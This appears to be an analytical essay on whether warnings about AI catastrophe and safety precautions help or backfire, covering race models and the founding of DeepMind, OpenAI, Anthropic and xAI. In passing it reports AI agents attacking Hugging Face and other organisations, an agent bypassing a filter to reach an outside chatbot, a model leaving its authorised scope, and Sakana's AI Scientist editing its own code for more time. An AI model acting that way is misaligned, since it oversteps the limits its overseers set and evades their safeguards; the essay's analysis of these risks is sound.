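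Like a failed Y2K test, these repairs are good evidence that the flaws existed. They are weaker evidence of how much harm they prevented. The Y2K fault would have occurred automatically in an unrepaired program, but a security flaw does damage only if an attacker finds it, can use it and has a reason to. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, calls Mythos "legitimately impressive" at finding bugs, but complains that the security industry has once again panicked over something new and forgotten how attackers usually get into organisations.

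A better test will come from systems that nobody repairs. Dash expects millions of apps and devices never to receive updates, and volunteer programmers may not be able to keep up with the reports they get. If attackers get models as capable as Mythos and unpatched systems suffer far more break-ins than similar patched ones, the precautions probably prevented a lot of harm. If break-ins hardly change, Elze was right. The comparison needs some care because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, which could make things worse for anyone who doesn't install it. Y2K repairs, by contrast, tended to help even people who had made none themselves.

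### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

By the summer, the warnings were about how AI systems behaved as well as how people misused them. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that in July its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

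On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

Later that month OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model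 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

President Trump would not slow the AI industry down, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and had no legal force.

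If no catastrophe comes in the next few years, we will learn little from that alone about whether these pauses were needed. A delay of a few weeks at one or two companies seems unlikely to avert a catastrophe unless the companies used the time to fix something important. The internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are more informative because they revealed a fault before release. They support the moderate warning that the model would sometimes have gone beyond what its users allowed, but they cannot show whether this would have caused anything worse than the summer's incidents.

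### Could preventing small failures allow a larger one?

In all these cases people assumed that preventing harm was worth trying. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures may make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Cappelen and colleagues, who published the paper in 2025, apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

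1. A safety failure is certain to occur at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

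The argument implies that we shouldn't provide safety measures that allow the danger to grow. It does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those precautions don't obviously have that effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the number of years an AI system has been gaining power. Without precautions the system fails in year 2 and does 4 units of harm, while with them any failure comes in year 5 and does 25 units. If failure is certain, precautions are a mistake. But if they leave only a 10 per cent chance of failure, the expected harm is 2.5 units, which is less than the 4 units without them. In this example precautions are worth taking whenever they bring the chance of failure below 16 per cent.

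Cappelen and colleagues call the hope of such a reduction "optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Safety also requires precision while destruction doesn't, so each further improvement is harder to make. And even if AI helps with safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and a brief lapse late on could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a catastrophic one is nearly certain whatever people do, and the argument depends on that claim.

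A second reply is that we can mitigate a failure, or reduce the damage it does, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same three obstacles and may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures can both prevent a fall and soften it. If the rock had handles, for example, the climber could grab one on the way down, and letting her climb higher might be sensible.

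The third reply, holism, is about more than the first failure. One version relies on AI's benefits outweighing the harm, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a gamble. In another, people learn from a failure and prevent worse ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make each climb worse, repeating the climb only adds to the damage, and that the lessons may come too slowly.

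A third version of holism uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. The first disaster would then be a larger one, but of course we should still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead people to take precautions that prevent them.

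Their reply shows a difference between the climber and AI. A broken leg ends the climb, but an AI accident that kills 10,000 people ends AI development only if people decide to stop. If they continue, the accident has saved nobody and the larger disaster may still follow. The case for allowing early failures therefore depends on how people would react to them, and Cappelen and colleagues offer little evidence about that.

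One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* also objected that the main safety measure many people want is to pause or halt AI development. Halting is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk, and the third premise doesn't hold for it. The premise could hold for a short pause in which people fixed minor faults before carrying on.

### Do small incidents wake people up?

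A warning shot is a limited AI accident or misuse that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that such events will lead people to act in time. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the book's online supplement, they recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They think the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

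In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe incidents that they say people would once have taken as warning signs. Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", for instance, tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. They write that people responded with "a collective shrug" because these systems were weak and the settings often artificial. After such incidents, slightly more serious attempts would no longer be news.

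Dillon and Tinsley's finding that harmless-looking near misses make people less careful gives this some support. Real cyberattacks also suggest that people react mainly to harm they can see. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was technically simpler and never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House became involved.

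False alarms about AI may already have done some damage. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount predictions of catastrophe because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end. Critics who complain of false alarms seldom cite a dated prediction that failed. They often cite proposals to regulate models of a certain size, which someone can support without predicting disaster. But a proposal with a very low threshold can sound like a false alarm. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society classed some models as potential existential risks at a level of computing power that publicly available models had already passed.

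Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt how much people would learn from a serious accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies can't trace bad behaviour to its cause in this way, so the companies retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If this is right, there is less reason to hope that people will learn from AI failures, though they could still decide to build less powerful systems.

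People might also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that people survive to involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI's help, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. They cite Covid-19 as a missed opportunity. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even that possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus experiments worldwide.

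Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025, and events the following summer partly contradicted it. AI agents attacked real organisations, and the companies responsible stopped some of their training and held back a product. That was more than a shrug, although the companies chose most of the measures themselves and Trump refused to impose a slowdown. Strom suggested that someone had staged the incidents, which shows that even a real attack may not persuade people who already distrust those giving the warning.

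Governments may respond strongly to a shock and still choose the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough people in government already wanted the ban and had prepared for it.

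## Why might a warning of danger make rivals build faster?

A warning of AI catastrophe implies that AI will be very powerful, which gives a developer who believes it reason both to fear the technology and to want to have it first. If the desire is stronger than the fear, the developer builds faster. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes an earlier complaint that a winner-takes-all race makes a "supposedly dangerous technology seem desirable".

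Several researchers have built formal models of such races. They disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster slows rivals down, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether one competitor's restraint would make anyone safer.

### One firm's decision

Suppose racing costs a firm 30 and raises its chance of winning a prize from 0.1 to 0.5. If the firm believes the prize is worth 50, the extra chance is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it would expect to lose 10 by racing. If a warning then convinces the firm that the technology is far more powerful and the prize is worth 100, the extra chance is worth 40, and it would expect to gain 10 by racing.

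So far the firm has accepted only half of the warning. Suppose it also comes to believe that its own racing would add 0.05 to the chance of a disaster in which it would lose 1,000. The expected loss of 50 turns the gain of 10 into a net loss of 40, so the firm stops.

But a firm can believe in the danger and still race. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster whatever it does, because others will build the technology anyway, it expects to lose 200 either way, and racing still leaves it 10 better off. If it thinks its rivals are reckless, and that its own racing would therefore cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, racing leaves it 20 better off. The decision depends on how much danger the firm thinks its own racing adds, rather than on the total danger. In this example, the firm won't race if it thinks doing so adds more than one percentage point.

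### When the rival faces the same choice

People often defend racing to build AI by saying that if we don't build it, our rivals will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, disputes the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does. Whether an AI race is one depends on where the danger comes from.

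The example extends to two equally good firms that compete for the prize of 100, and one of them will certainly win it. Each has a 50% chance if both race or neither does, but a firm that races alone has a 90% chance. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| Danger that racing adds | Neither races | Only this firm races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
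| 0.05 if anyone races | 50 | 10 | −40 | −30 |
| 0.05 for each firm that races | 50 | 10 | −40 | −80 |

If racing adds no danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would each gain 30 by agreeing not to race, but each could then gain another 10 by cheating. A fine of 40 would deter cheating only if inspectors caught more than a quarter of cheats, so a binding agreement needs verification as well as penalties.

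If the danger is the same whether one firm races or both do, each firm does best by copying its rival. Each would keep an agreement not to race if it were confident that the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence as the same kind of trust problem. It argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, because it could provoke a war and leave too little time to develop ways to control the system.

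If each firm that races adds its own 0.05, neither firm races even if it expects the other to.

States can also respond to a warning by attacking a rival. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may lead them to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control but may also make a preventive war less likely. A warning that convinced them could therefore reduce the risk of AI escaping control while making a preventive war more likely.

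### Racing to the precipice

In the example, firms choose only whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
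3. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

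The table gives the chance of disaster for a few other cases, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

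Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding more teams usually does. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

These teams fully understand the danger and know that their own corner-cutting adds to it, but they do it anyway because they also care who wins. The model doesn't include a public warning, but one could easily make things worse by attracting more teams or by convincing each team that a rival's victory would be intolerable. A warning could also help if it persuaded teams to merge or to agree on common aims, both of which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. They add that teams able to coordinate could agree to take more precautions than the model predicts.

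### Harm that cancels out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team has a reason for restraint because taking more care makes its own AI safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) removes most of this reason by considering the moment when two players could each deploy a very powerful AI. One will lead and the other will follow, and a disaster would hurt both equally.

Suppose deployment costs 30, the winner's prize is 100, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, and each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The leader expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 30 = −150. The follower gets no prize but faces the same danger, so it expects −200. Each player would therefore rather lead, even though the leader also expects a large loss.

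In general, let V be the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the AI is safe and D each player's loss in a disaster. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π. D doesn't affect this comparison because both players suffer the same loss whoever leads. But deployment has a positive expected return only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the example, these thresholds are 37.5 and 287.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because a player there deploys despite expecting a loss. If D is 2,000, the upper threshold rises to 537.5 and the lower one doesn't change.

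In this version of the model, a more frightening warning doesn't slow anyone down, and it speeds players up only if it also makes the prize look bigger. But fear of disaster alone can speed up a player that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AI a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.75. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, leading has an extra value of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the loss is 2,000, the premium is 100. Both players might think they are the more careful one, though at least one would be wrong. The players who most fear a disaster and most distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to hurry.

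The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. We can relax this by supposing that the rival might wait too, in which case nothing happens and both players get 0. In the original example, waiting is then better than leading if the chance that the rival waits is above 25 per cent. If the loss from the disaster is 2,000, a chance above 12.5 per cent is enough. So when a rival might wait, a worse disaster does deter deployment, because a player needs less confidence that the rival will wait for waiting to be the better choice.

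This helps to explain why other models give more hopeful results. Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's assumption seems reasonable for the last days of a race between enemies, but too pessimistic for a race in which each side can still see and respond to what the other does.

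Tan expects even a warning shot to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is to make developers pay a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make them as cautious as society would want. Nobody could pay that if D is the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would help. The other way is to share the prize, and in the example above the loser would have to receive about 47 per cent of it. It is hard to imagine states agreeing to such a treaty if they expect the winner to dominate the loser.

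### Can rivals see each other stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that developing the technology is itself dangerous and that only the leading firm's progress adds to the danger. If both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

Suppose another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent but carries a 5 per cent chance of wiping them out. If its rival has stopped, the firm should stop too. If its rival is still going, stopping may leave the firm behind without reducing the danger. In this model, the two messages in a warning have opposite effects. A firm that now expects a 6 per cent gain from the next month instead of 3 will carry on past this point, while one that learns the danger is higher than it thought will want to stop earlier.

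When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped, because it knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With fast but imperfect monitoring, they always stop eventually, but they may go somewhat too far because each would prefer to stop second.

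Trust between rivals matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who never stops. If firms think this is likely, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or never, and when trust is high, two reasonable firms almost always stop. Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

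The information that helps here is different from the information that hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*. These firms learn whether a rival has stopped, while the teams in that paper learn how close their rivals are. An inspector could try to confirm that a company has stopped training without revealing how far it had got. This might also reduce a problem Tan sees in verification, which is that a side that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

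In this model, a firm that stops can never start again. Real pauses are harder to trust because companies can resume, so an agreement between them would require continual checks that nobody had.

### Fear without a rival

A warning might also weaken prevention where there is no race. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider people who care about their descendants and don't value a benefit less merely because it comes later. They don't need to discount the future much for their own deaths, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind, but nobody can if humanity is extinct. If people think there is a chance M of extinction each year, and births balance deaths, they should multiply a benefit's value by 1 − M for each year they have to wait for it.

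If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit of 100 in fifty years' time is worth about 95 now. At 2 per cent a year, it is worth about 36, so someone who would have paid 60 for it before hearing a warning might refuse afterwards. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who believe the risk of extinction is higher become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it, unless they believe that a particular measure would work.

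That exception matters because a project that ends the danger for good is worth more when the danger is greater. A project that removes the danger for only one year, after which the risk returns to 2 per cent a year, is worth less than it would be in a safer world, because there is less future to save. The model therefore gives a reason to name a remedy when giving a warning, and to explain why the remedy should last. It is a theory about what rational people would do, and Growiec and Prettner don't test whether frightened people behave this way.

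### A warning from a competitor

A developer that hears a warning from a competitor may suspect a trick to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories that each collect private evidence of danger, then decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other.

The paper finds that laboratories require too high a level of risk before they will act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. It also finds that a laboratory can destroy trust in all the evidence it shares by disclosing only its most alarming evidence.

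A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the rival giving it might be bluffing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of serious danger, and that its rival would certainly raise the alarm if there were. If the rival would make an honest mistake and raise the alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was no danger, a warning should raise the laboratory's estimate to 83 per cent. If the rival would also bluff, bringing its false alarm rate to 40 per cent, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 38 per cent.

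The paper's remedy is for rivals to be close to being able to verify the evidence themselves, which would make bluffing risky. But a laboratory may need a fairly advanced system of its own to check a warning about an advanced system, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals take more risks when they know they are close in capability. Outside inspectors whom both laboratories trust might avoid this problem.

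### The letter to Roosevelt

A letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, is a famous example of a warning that helped start a weapons programme. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of it and Albert Einstein signed it. They wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They recommended that the government keep in touch with physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help speed up experiments.

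Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee on uranium. Its early work was slow and cheap, and the American programme became a serious effort to build a bomb only after British scientists reported in 1941 that one was feasible. So the letter helped start the programme, but the United States might well have built the bomb without it.

German scientists had given their own government a similar message. In April 1939 the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Ministry that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to have it would gain an unsurpassable advantage. Germany's programme never came close to a bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

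Szilard and Einstein were asking for the research that followed their letter, so it was not a warning that backfired. They feared a bomb in German hands and had good reason to think that American haste would reduce that danger. By contrast, someone who warns that any developer could lose control of AI is describing a danger that haste would increase, whoever wins. The American physicists did consider one danger that didn't depend on who built the bomb first, which was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they were able to calculate that it would not.

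The letter was also private, unlike most warnings about AI. Secrecy did not stop the idea from spreading, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

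## Did warnings about AI speed up its development?

Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, said in July 2026 that he had unintentionally sped up the AI race by helping to found OpenAI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he had wanted a counterweight to Google, but some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, which became another leader in the field.

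OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar claim about Yudkowsky in February 2023. He tweeted that Yudkowsky, who had written about superintelligence for about twenty years, had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

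Warnings strongly influenced who built advanced AI. They probably also brought the commercial race forward by about a year, but better chips and methods would have led to a race anyway. The evidence varies a lot by company. Sometimes we can see that fear moved someone to act, or that a worried person supplied the money, but in other cases we know only that one event followed another.

### DeepMind's first investors

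Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute originally aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI and only later focused on the danger of an unfriendly one. Its conference, the Singularity Summit, attracted people who took AGI seriously, whether they feared it or wanted to build it.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who was helping to fund the institute, and Thiel's firm invested about $2.25 million. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was another early investor. He had come to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky's work.

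There is good evidence about the funding, but less about why Thiel invested. The introduction doesn't show that warnings about AI persuaded him, and he may simply have thought DeepMind was a good investment. Hassabis and Legg had wanted to build AGI before they met him. Legg took the danger seriously, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, but that doesn't show that he started the company out of fear.

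Thiel's investment in DeepMind probably mattered more than its size suggests, because few investors in 2010 would listen to anyone who proposed to build AGI. That had changed by 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported $650 million. If Thiel had said no, Hassabis and Legg might have found another backer a little later, or gone to work for Google directly.

### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

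Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be impossible to control. Musk recommended it that August and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book in a blog post and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

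*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' messages that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

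Altman concluded that he should start a laboratory by adding two beliefs of his own to Bostrom's book, which doesn't itself imply that readers should start one. He believed that nobody could stop AI and that Google should not be first. In the models of competition, much the same beliefs make a frightened firm race, because restraint looks useless if a less careful rival will carry on.

In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the AI laboratory he was planning. He also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but thought it best to get the laboratory going before releasing the letter. Out of fear of AI, he therefore planned both to build it and to restrain it.

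Musk later testified to a similar motive. He said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he said, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook would.

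By the 2026 trial, both sides had a lot to gain from their versions of this history. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had pushed for a profit-making structure and left when he couldn't have full control, according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle who was right about the founding.

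The emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony, though they also need careful reading. Altman was asking for help from Musk, a rich man well known for fearing AI, so he had good reason to present the project as a response to that fear. The evidence that fear motivated Musk is stronger, since he wrote privately in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

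Much of this fear was about who would control AI rather than whether anyone could control it. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that he and Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, later called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" (The Decoder (2024)). If de Freitas is right, the founders raced to prevent a danger that was partly imaginary. The danger also differed from the one in Bostrom's book, because a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it.

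Fear sometimes led them to think about slowing a competitor instead of building faster. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and urged him to try. Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, but he did know how to fund a rival.

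Musk also kept asking officials to act. Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026) reports his testimony that he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015. In July 2017 Sutskever sent him a plan for OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and within a week Musk was urging a meeting of US governors to regulate AI. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* cites these events as an example of how the most worried people became the ones who hurried towards AGI. The governors didn't regulate AI, and OpenAI, which Musk was funding, kept growing.

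### Would OpenAI have existed without Musk?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also made its funding look much larger than it was. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk insisted on $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to an OpenAI blog post that Fortune (2024) summarised.

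One of those donors was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI risk one of its main concerns. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That grant and Musk's gifts made up about half of the donations.

In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk (Fortune (2026)). Altman was trying to persuade Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so this may have been flattery. Still, the claim is plausible, because Musk helped recruit Sutskever from Google, and the promise of $1 billion must have made it easier for other researchers to leave secure jobs.

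Researchers seem to have joined OpenAI for its mission as well as the money. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone there. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000, but also reported that his new colleagues felt DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A laboratory that offered only high pay would have struggled to compete with Google for researchers.

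### Anthropic and xAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021 to found Anthropic. They have said concern about safety was a main reason, and Musk said in 2026 that they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Tallinn led an early $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to prevent AI catastrophe, led a $580 million round the next year.

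The evidence about motives and funding is therefore strong, but Anthropic isn't a separate case of a warning leading to a new laboratory, because its founders came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, some of them might have stayed at Google, where Dario Amodei had worked before.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back from the public until March 2023, saying at the time that it didn't want to speed up AI progress. By 2026 it was competing as hard as its rivals. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes both companies' safety principles as giving way to "an arms race for market share".

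It is less clear whether warnings led Musk to start his own AI company, xAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk had funded, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it, and in July he launched xAI. But he had registered the company on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter was published, so the letter can't have prompted him to start it.

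Musk's earlier fears about AI may have sped up its development. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) presented both men as trying to build superintelligence in order to save humanity from it. In 2026 Musk sounded more resigned when he explained his decision to build AI. He told *The Economist* that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI and that one could be sad about it "or join the club", as MyJoyOnline reports. The judge in his lawsuit found it "ironic" that he was building the same technology despite the risks his lawyers described. He may also have wanted to make a profit or beat Altman, and the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

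The table compares the early money from people close to the warnings with what large technology companies paid later.

| Company | Early money | Later money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $2.25 million from Thiel's firm | Google paid a reported $650 million for the company (2014) |
| OpenAI | $38 million from Musk and $30 million from Open Philanthropy | Microsoft invested $1 billion (2019) and reportedly $10 billion more (2023) |
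| Anthropic | Rounds of $124 million and $580 million, led by Tallinn and FTX | Amazon promised up to $4 billion (2023) |

The early funding was small but hard to replace, because ordinary investors at the time thought AGI was a fantasy. Later funding was much larger and came from companies that wanted products and profits. These companies might have spent as much on AI if nobody had ever warned about it, although they would have funded different laboratories.

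### Causes that needed no warning

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their small company a few months later. Other technology firms started hiring people who understood deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, because it improved products they already sold, such as photo search and speech recognition.

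Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft had followed DeepMind's work around 2015 because neural networks seemed likely to produce breakthroughs in fields such as language translation, and Microsoft wanted them too. He didn't mention any fear that Google would misuse AGI.

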